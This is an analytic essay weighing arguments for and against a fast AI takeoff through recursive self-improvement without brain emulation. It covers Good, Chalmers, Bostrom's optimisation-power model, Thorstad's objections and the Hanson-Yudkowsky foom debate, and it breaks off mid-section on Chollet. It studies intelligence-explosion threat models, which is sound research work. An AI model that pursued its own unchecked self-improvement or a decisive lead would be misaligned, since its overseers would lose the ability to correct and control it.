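# The case for a fast AI takeoff without brain emulation: arguments and evidence

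## What is a fast takeoff, and why separate coded AI from copied brains?

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good sketched how one might happen, and researchers have disagreed ever since about whether his reasoning is sound. The length matters because governments usually have years to study a new technology before its full effects arrive, and in a fast takeoff they would not.

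Writers draw the line between fast and slow takeoffs in different places. The best-known scheme comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. "A year or less" therefore covers Bostrom's fast class and the quick end of his moderate one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford, draw the line closer to a year, counting months, weeks or days as fast and years or decades as slow.

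Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, measures takeoff speed differently, by world economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that he calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extremely rapid by historical standards, so two people can agree about what will happen and disagree about whether to call it slow.

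The yardsticks can also give different results in practice. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's intelligence changes, not the rate at which the world around it changes. In principle, a takeoff could happen inside a company's data centres while the rest of the economy carried on much as before, at least for a while.

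### Arrival, duration and jumps

People arguing about takeoff often conflate three questions: when AI will reach human level, how long it will then take to far surpass it, and whether progress will include a discontinuity (a jump far above the earlier trend).

You can infer little about how long a takeoff will last from when human-level AI arrives. Someone could expect human-level AI in a century and superintelligence within a week after that, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of slow progress. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, a scenario famous for its early dates, may be consistent with gradual progress afterwards.

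How long a takeoff lasts is also a separate question from whether it involves a jump. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defines a discontinuous takeoff as one much faster than some historical extrapolation would have predicted, and a fast takeoff as one that is very rapid. If the trend was already steep, a takeoff can be fast without breaking from it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal carries a paper about it, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, even though the rate of progress is the same. Much of the evidence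 against jumps, such as the fact that most technologies improve in small steps, is therefore not evidence against speed.

The answers affect one another, though. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that if weaker AI systems speed up research well before human level, progress is smoother and human level also arrives sooner. Someone who stops believing in a sudden jump may therefore have to expect human-level AI earlier.

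Two more terms describe a possible cause of speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement: AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. (Carlsmith keeps that phrase for one particular system that repeatedly improves itself. The wider sense is now common.)

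A fast takeoff doesn't strictly need a feedback loop. Bostrom also considers a project that reaches human level and then gets much further just by buying more hardware. Nor does a feedback loop guarantee an explosion. Grace gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, they save 0.05% of their time and produce the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. That is a feedback loop, but its effect is too small to notice. The dispute is about how strong the loop becomes once the tool does most of the work of improving itself.

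### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular human brain as software. Non-emulation AI is AI that people make by writing code or training a model on data, without copying a brain. This second route looks like the obvious one today, but it did not always. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought emulation offered the best chance of reaching human-level machines within a century. In a well-known 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that takeoff would be gradual.

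Hanson's method, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* from the same year, starts with a scan detailed enough to show each part of each neuron. It combines the scan with a model of how each type of part turns input signals into output signals, and runs the two together on a big enough computer. The result should behave as the original brain would, without anyone having to understand how the mind works. *The Singularity and economic history*, a 2011 blog post, agrees with Hanson for the same underlying reason, that nature has already optimised the brain so much.

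The speed in Hanson's argument is economic speed. By Hanson's estimates the population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years, farming populations about every 900 years, and industrial output about every 15. Each switch multiplied the growth rate by somewhere between 60 and 250. Another switch of that size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson writes "a week to a month", which doesn't quite follow from those figures.)

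Hanson reasons that no improvement to a single sector could cause such a speedup, since each sector is a small share of the economy. Human labour, however, is scarce in every sector, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Emulations would supply labour. The first might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. In *The Age of Em*, a later book on the same theme, Hanson imagines training one emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. Growth would speed up because factories can turn out machine workers faster than families can raise human ones, because computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because a bigger computer industry would improve computers faster still.

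Hanson says explicitly that none of this depends on the machines getting any smarter. His *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) describes a shift, taking less than a decade, to a world economy that doubles every month or faster. That is abrupt by any historical standard, but it takes longer than a year, so it is not quite a fast takeoff.

Still, emulation offers a simple argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains already show that the design works. Once one emulation runs, copying it immediately supplies skilled workers, some of whom could work on improving emulations. Grace reports that Bostrom thought this work would probably get easier after the first human-level emulation, because it would consist of editing software rather than expensive scanning.

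Someone arguing for a fast takeoff without brain emulation has more to show. People must find a workable design without a brain to copy, and then they or the AI itself must improve it quickly. Neither step guarantees the other, since a design that took seventy years to find might take another seventy to improve much.

Hanson claimed cheap copying as an advantage of brain emulations, but coded AI has it too. A trained model is a file, and a company can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers as soon as AI reaches expert level, assuming it costs no more to run than present systems. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours,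 roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a factor of ten error in either direction.

Researchers are still far from emulating a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the job into recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and running the resulting model in some kind of body. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics. Even a small mammal's brain could produce exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data.

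Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the latest landmark, a map of the complete male fruit fly brain. Within weeks, people were posting videos of the virtual fly playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demos worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber demo had said that it was overtrained on one music track and barely used the visual input. Alexander had already judged Hanson's emulation-first view less likely because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, and nothing since then has suggested otherwise.

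### From hand-written code to trained networks

"Explicitly coded" AI once suggested programmers writing a mind down line by line. Cyc was an extreme case. By 2008 its builders had spent 23 years entering millions of pieces of commonsense knowledge, mostly by hand. They hoped Cyc would eventually have enough knowledge to read everything else by itself. For today's language models, programmers instead write code that lays out a network and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the network predicts text or completes tasks well. Programmers don't write those settings themselves and can't read them the way they read code.

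In the classic picture of a takeoff, a program edits its own source code. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". Yudkowsky had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a first program able to start this process. A trained network has no comparable source code for its own thinking, but it can help produce a successor by doing AI research. It can suggest a change to the training method, write the code, run the experiment and generate new data. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred to talk about "capability gain" in general, and cited Go-playing programs that had improved very quickly without anything like a seed AI.

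Much of the older reasoning still applies after the change. If AI systems become better than people at everything AI research requires, each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, whether the systems edit themselves or train replacements. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats this level of ability as sufficient for very rapid growth, and places the remaining disagreement in what happens before AI reaches it. Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it, so the acceleration should build up visibly. That seems a good argument against a seed AI appearing without warning, but it is a much weaker argument against a takeoff that builds up over two years and then finishes in six months.

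Trained networks make Bostrom's fast class, a takeoff over minutes to days, considerably harder to defend. An edited program can run again in seconds, whereas a new frontier model needs a training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training, but it is unclear how far either approach can go. Long training runs are less of a problem for the claim that a takeoff could fit within a year. But only four three-month runs fit in a year one after another, so even that would probably require large gains from each generation or some way to avoid the long runs.

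### What goes into AI progress, and what counts as evidence

Better AI comes from better algorithms (the methods for building and training a model), better data, more computing power, and researchers who choose and test ideas. Developers use computing power to train the final model, run it for users, and test research ideas, usually at a smaller scale. The share used for testing ideas is called experimental compute. If the number of AI researchers suddenly grew, they would all need the same machines, so experimental compute is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however much the other inputs grow.

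Chan and colleagues separate hardware advances, which bring more or better computing power, from software advances, which improve the algorithms, data, code and working methods. The feedback loop through software is much faster because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction. For a takeoff of a year or less, most of the progress has to come from software, and most of the recent arguments focus on it.

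The evidence comes in four kinds. One is reasoning from premises. Grace rewrote Bostrom's chapter as ten numbered steps, so a sceptic can point to the step that fails, and added that the argument did not seem to hold. Another is historical analogy, such as Hanson's growth eras, which is more concrete but easier to abuse because there are many analogies to choose from. Alexander complains that steam engines and computers suggest a slow takeoff while nuclear bombs suggest a fast one.

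Researchers build growth models by taking an equation from the economics of innovation, estimating its terms from past data and running it forward. This produces numerical forecasts, but the forecasts assume that a relationship economists have checked against growth of a few percent a year still holds when growth is many times faster, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

Direct measurement covers what AI systems can do now and whether the companies that use them are making faster progress. It is the most persuasive kind of evidence for anyone who distrusts the other three, but the hardest for outsiders to get. Companies use these systems internally first, and what they publish about them is incomplete and uneven. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making standard reports compulsory.

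## Does an intelligence explosion follow once AI can design better AI?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences to argue that it does. Broken into steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
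4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of Good's argument is hard to dispute. If people built the machine, and the machine is better than people at building machines, it can presumably build something better than itself. But Good gave no reason for the last step, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

A fast takeoff requires gains that are both large and quick, and Good's two sentences don't guarantee either. Suppose the machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which designs one 5% more intelligent, which designs one 2.5% more intelligent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Or suppose the gains don't shrink, but each one takes ten years.

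Good came closest to supporting the step with a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, then twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. This amounts to a guess, which Good didn't defend, that going beyond human level is cheap once you have reached it.

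Good wasn't relying on brain emulation, though. He thought simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would raise nearly that much. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. For 1965, this is a very good description of how developers now train AI.

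The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and by Good's reasoning there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one. Pupils' brains have limited capacity, and a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI designers may escape these limits, since they can change the learner as well as the lessons. Good's argument then depends on this feature of AI, and needs evidence that it makes enough of a difference.

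### From human level to far beyond it

Two years before that reply, Chalmers (2010) had tried in *The Singularity* to strengthen Good's argument. He uses "AI" for systems of at least human level, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. These predictions hold only if nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in going further.

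By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He thinks "within years" would be reasonable too, but the conclusion he officially defends is compatible with a takeoff lasting a generation or more, so it is far weaker than the claim that takeoff will be fast.

Emulation comes in at the start, where Chalmers has to show that there will be human-level AI at all. He gives two arguments. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation will be as intelligent as the original. The other is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. In the 2012 reply, Chalmers gives emulation the primary role, because evolution might have needed enormous complexity or luck. (However rarely intelligence evolves, the creatures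 asking the question will always live somewhere that it did.)

Setting emulation aside therefore removes Chalmers's preferred reason for expecting human-level AI, but it does little to weaken the case for a fast takeoff. The dispute about takeoff speed is about what happens after AI reaches human level, so a sceptic can grant that it will. Trained models that already write software and carry out research tasks are also more direct evidence that people can build human-level AI without scanning a brain.

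The next stage of Chalmers's argument, from AI to AI+, is stronger without emulation. It requires an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because improving it may only make the copy of a brain more accurate. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

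The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get past human level, after which more intelligent systems can look for new methods. That seems fair, although a method that was easy to improve up to human level could become much harder to improve at that point.

Good doesn't support the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers identifies the assumption it needs, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, it gets better at designing other intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. This rules out gains that shrink with each generation. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations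 as it takes to reach AI++.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He says small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design, and his example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person designs nothing of importance. David Thorstad makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, a single example from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't show that gains will continue over many generations. Second, the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

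Both objections seem right to the extent that the proportionality thesis rests on Turing. Chalmers had recognized this weak point. In his reply to 26 commentaries, he regretted that none had concentrated on the thesis and said that the success of his argument "may turn largely on those issues".

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that even if designs soon stopped getting cleverer, machines could become faster and more numerous, a kind of growth Ray Solomonoff had modelled in 1985. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did on the Manhattan Project in five years. It would be far beyond any human, even if none of its individual thoughts were. The argument works for coded AI as well as for emulations, but it depends on someone supplying the hardware rather than on cleverer designs.

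### What a digital mind has that a brain lacks

Speed and numbers are among the seven advantages of digital minds that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at the Singularity Institute, listed in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses many of the same advantages and is the source of most of the figures below. Some of the advantages are clearer for emulations and others for trained models.

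| Advantage | Why a brain lacks it | Does non-emulation AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| More computing resources | A brain has to fit in a skull; a computer can fill a warehouse | Yes |
| Faster communication | Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, light at 300 million | Yes |
| Serial depth (more steps one after another in a given time) | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second; a processor runs about 2 billion cycles | Yes, but a model needs a vast number of operations for each step of its reasoning |
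| Duplicability | A new human takes decades to raise and train | Yes |
| Editability | Experimenting on living brains is slow and risky | Partly: developers can change the training or adjust the network, but can't read it like ordinary code |
| Goal coordination | Members of a human group want different things | Possibly, depending on how the copies behave when they work together |
| Improved rationality | Evolution left people with biases | Unclear, since models learn from human writing |

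Another advantage Bostrom lists is memory sharing, which trained AI can probably do better than emulations. Copies of one program can pool what they have learned if they store it in the same format, but he expects early emulations couldn't do this.

These are good reasons to think that human-level AI would soon be more useful than one human researcher, and probably than a great many. They are weaker evidence about speed. AI wouldn't necessarily do science ten million times faster just because processors run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. It may have to wait for experiments, and twice as many researchers don't always make twice as much progress.

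### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's formula separates how much work goes into improving an AI from how hard the AI is to improve:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone says how to measure both quantities. It still shows that a takeoff could be fast even if improvement gets no easier, provided that effort grows quickly enough.

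Bostrom expects the effort going into improving an AI system to grow in two phases. When the system reaches human level, its developers still do most of the work, and success brings them money and staff. If the system keeps improving, its own contribution eventually exceeds that of its developers and the rest of the world combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, every gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into the next improvement.

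The speed of improvement then depends on recalcitrance. If the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. Exponential growth isn't necessarily fast. As Thorstad points out, something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. To grow that much in one year, it would have to double about every five weeks.

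In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises and equals 1/*I*. People supply a constant effort *c*, which is enough to double the system's intelligence every 18 months. As the system begins to contribute, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. After the crossover, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months. It has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when it becomes infinite in the equation. Bostrom says that physical limits would break the pattern before then. Even in this example, the process takes a year and a half from the crossover, though everything after the first doubling takes less than eleven months.

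Bostrom suggests three reasons why recalcitrance might be low for coded AI. An otherwise complete system might lack a single insight and leap past human level as soon as someone supplied it. A system might also contain a general reasoner that improves unnoticed while its specialised parts still give better answers, and then suddenly overtakes them. Finally, people might overestimate the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the two are almost the same point on the scale of possible minds, so an AI that took decades to reach the first could reach the second in a month.

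None of this shows that low recalcitrance is likely. Thorstad says that the missing insight and the hidden reasoner mostly restate the hope that progress will be easy. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* had made a similar complaint years earlier. One of them noted that in the cases of the hidden reasoner and the misjudged scale, people fail to notice steady progress, which is different from progress becoming easy. You could also tell the missing-insight story about any unfinished project.

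Bostrom also thought that an AI's knowledge might be easy to expand. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Another commenter asked how an AI that reads so fast could have reached human level without already reading most of the internet. This objection has held up, because developers now train models on huge amounts of text from the start. An AI that reaches human level would therefore not have a large store of unread text left to learn from.

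The hardware argument has held up better, though in a changed form. Bostrom observed that a program running on a PC could run on thousands of times more hardware for only a million dollars, but warned that the first human-level AI might already need an expensive supercomputer. Frontier models do need enormous data centres, and nobody can quickly buy a thousand times more of them. But those data centres can run many copies of a finished model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run perhaps the equivalent of millions of researchers.

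This makes optimisation power the stronger half of Bostrom's case. One commenter doubted that a single project's AI could contribute as much as the rest of the world, and Bostrom had offered no figures to show that it could. A contribution that large would be much more plausible with millions of expert-level copies of the AI.

### If good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's most important general objection is that research runs into diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so handing the work to AI wouldn't remove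 it.

Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability takes 50% more work than the one before. The AI doing the work has also doubled in ability, so it finishes in three-quarters of the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes four and a half, and the whole series, however long, is over within two years. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, progress would slow down instead. The break-even point is where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

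So diminishing returns have to be steep to stop the acceleration, and in one of Thorstad's own examples they aren't steep enough. He cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law (a doubling about every two years). That drop was spread over about 21 doublings, so each one took only about 15% more research than the one before.

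Thorstad uses the same eighteenfold figure against Bostrom, who had suggested that Moore's law came from roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that effort grew. He also says that, with the history corrected, Bostrom's model wouldn't produce even exponential growth. But the correction is too small to rule out exponential growth by itself, so his conclusion also depends on the claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware does.

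### What would "twice as intelligent" mean?

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people believe. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

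This evidence is hard to interpret because the shape of a curve depends on the scale. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than an opponent's should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers also concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

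The best solution is to make the argument without the concept of intelligence, as Chalmers shows. His argument needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself. The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate, and it has a natural scale, on which an AI is twice as good if it makes the same progress in half the time. This also answers Thorstad's complaint about Turing, because the scale measures design ability itself.

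An explosion in AI research ability matters outside AI research only if other abilities, such as doing physics or running a company, improve with it. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, though he expects that enough of them will. Thorstad's worry also still applies in a different form. If doubling AI's research ability takes ten times as much hardware, better hardware won't produce a fast takeoff, and the gains will have to come from software.

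### Limits and the burden of proof

Some of Thorstad's other reasons concern limits. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI makes nine-tenths of a job almost instantaneous and leaves the remaining tenth alone, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Thorstad later writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but by this arithmetic, it would only limit the speed. Ten times the present pace would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which might be enough for a fast takeoff.

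His claims about physical limits are well supported. The transistors he describes are only about ten atoms wide, packing them more densely makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. But these limits mostly affect hardware, and a year-long takeoff would depend mainly on software. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. That is true, but the range above human intelligence could be vast and still take centuries to explore.

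Thorstad also thinks the hypothesis is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Growth that accelerates for a while usually levels off. A famous 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, which has not happened. Bostrom accepts that nothing like a fast takeoff has ever happened outside myth and religion. So a low starting probability seems reasonable.

How unlikely an intelligence explosion is depends on how extreme a version is claimed. Thorstad argues against a sustained explosion in general intelligence that ends with machines at least as far above people as people are above mice. An AI could fall well short of that and still change the world within a year. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical response to such criticism, takes roughly this view, holding that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement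 could plausibly bring changes that matter for safety in a short time.

### What the premises leave open

A feedback loop in AI research speeds up if each doubling of ability takes less than twice the work of the one before, and if nothing else holds the research back. Reasoning from premises is enough to show this, but finding out how steeply returns diminish requires evidence. So *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, is about half philosophy and half empirical work.

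The premises also don't determine how long a takeoff would last. Suppose superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in whatever ability matters, and each generation of AI takes three months to train. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the takeoff takes 49 generations, or about twelve years. If each is twice as good, it takes seven generations, or 21 months. If each is ten times as good, it takes two generations, or six months. The proportionality thesis holds in all three cases, but only the last is a fast takeoff.

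## What do evolution and the history of technology say about sudden jumps?

Reasoning from premises can't settle how steeply returns to AI research diminish, so people have looked for earlier cases in which intelligence or technology improved quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which cases are relevant in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it far outpaces everything else.

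Yudkowsky thought this would take weeks or hours, and that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow many times faster, but he thought many competitors would share the growth. They disagreed at least as much about whether one project would get far ahead as about speed, and a takeoff could be fast even if none did.

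### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build tools that help build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can undercut most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to believe such a business plan. He thought no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

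The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to get better at improving its own computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding and broke up in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

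Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better software made the team more productive but didn't improve their brains, whereas an AI could use its work to directly improve its own ability to design. He guessed that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, would take AI from below human level to above it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, collects these estimates.

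Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI, since people still did nearly all of his team's work. Hanson's point about small insights is more useful. If progress comes from thousands of them, rivals will find or copy many, so no project is likely to leap ahead suddenly. But machines might find thousands of small insights very quickly.

Hanson also relied on the eras of economic growth he had used to estimate the effects of brain emulation. In a later version of the argument, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and criticises, he expects the next transition to take roughly a decade and says another might follow within a year or two. The critic asks how we should decide when to extrapolate like this, since nobody would use economic eras to estimate how quickly a nuclear bomb destroys a city. Hanson answered that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates.

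Both complaints seem fair. Hanson has only a few past transitions to go on, and human brains did the thinking in all of them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that past cases are a good guide when the new case closely resembles them, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. He thinks they are a poor guide when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. But if past cases are a poor guide to AI, he needs other evidence for a fast takeoff.

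### From ape to human

Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out promptly, the same multiplication would have doubled their number every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on the delay in each round as well as on the gain. For trained AI, a long training run is such a delay.

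The pile is only an illustration. For evidence that the gains could be large, Yudkowsky turns to human evolution:

1. Natural selection is a blind and inefficient way to design brains, and it worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals.
2. It didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
3. So better brains didn't become drastically harder to find as brains improved.
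4. An AI that redesigns itself would face a similar problem, but it would become a better designer with every gain.

He concludes that a self-improving AI should either get stuck early, as all AIs had by 2013, or enter a fast intelligence explosion. He expects few systems to stay between these two outcomes for long.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour more of it only while the benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Hominid brains kept growing for millions of years, and Yudkowsky infers that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

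This is decent evidence against a limit on intelligence just above the ape level, and some evidence against one just above ours. It is much weaker evidence about speed. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns, though he thinks his conclusion still holds. Nobody can tell from a few fossils how much harder each doubling of ability was than the last, because we have no scale for the abilities of extinct species.

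*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a more damaging objection from Christiano. Natural selection didn't favour chimpanzees that were good at science or inventing technology, because those talents would hardly have affected how many offspring they left. Simple changes that would have made them far better at both could therefore go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers want useful systems, so they will probably make easy improvements as they go.

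Yudkowsky argues that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping handaxes, yet the same brains can build nuclear plants. He concludes that some fairly small changes in design must bring very broad abilities, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

Christiano's objection considerably weakens the analogy, but it assumes that developers can tell what their systems are missing. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, poses a problem for his objection. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Alexander's post, pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on one standard measure of how well a model predicts text. But the writer Gwern Branwen replied that no one could tell from that score which practical abilities would appear, or when. Steady progress on what developers optimise can still bring abrupt changes in what a model can do.

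The other difficulty is culture, which lets humans build on what earlier generations learned. Yudkowsky considers whether much of our lead over chimpanzees was a one-time gain from acquiring that ability. Hanson thinks accumulated knowledge explains most of that lead. He imagines a group of people with improved brains isolated in a forest, and expects ordinary people with a civilisation to draw on to outcompete them.

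If Hanson is right, a better brain alone accounts for much less than the full gap between apes and humans. Trained AI can't simply repeat the gain humans got from sharing knowledge, because models already learn from a large share of what people have written. Copies of an AI might achieve another gain of this kind by pooling their discoveries much faster than people do, but we can't infer its size from human evolution.

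Even taken at face value, the analogy doesn't give a clear timescale. Alexander calculates that the seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are about 1.4% of the time since complex animals appeared, and that 1.4% of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about a year. That would be a fast takeoff, but he rightly calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

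### Surroundings and friction

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, gave culture an even bigger role in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is where he works.)

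Chollet argues that intelligence can't grow separately from a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild never properly acquire language. People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world, or even solve most of the major problems in their fields. He concludes that improving an AI's "brain" while its surroundings stay the same should achieve little.

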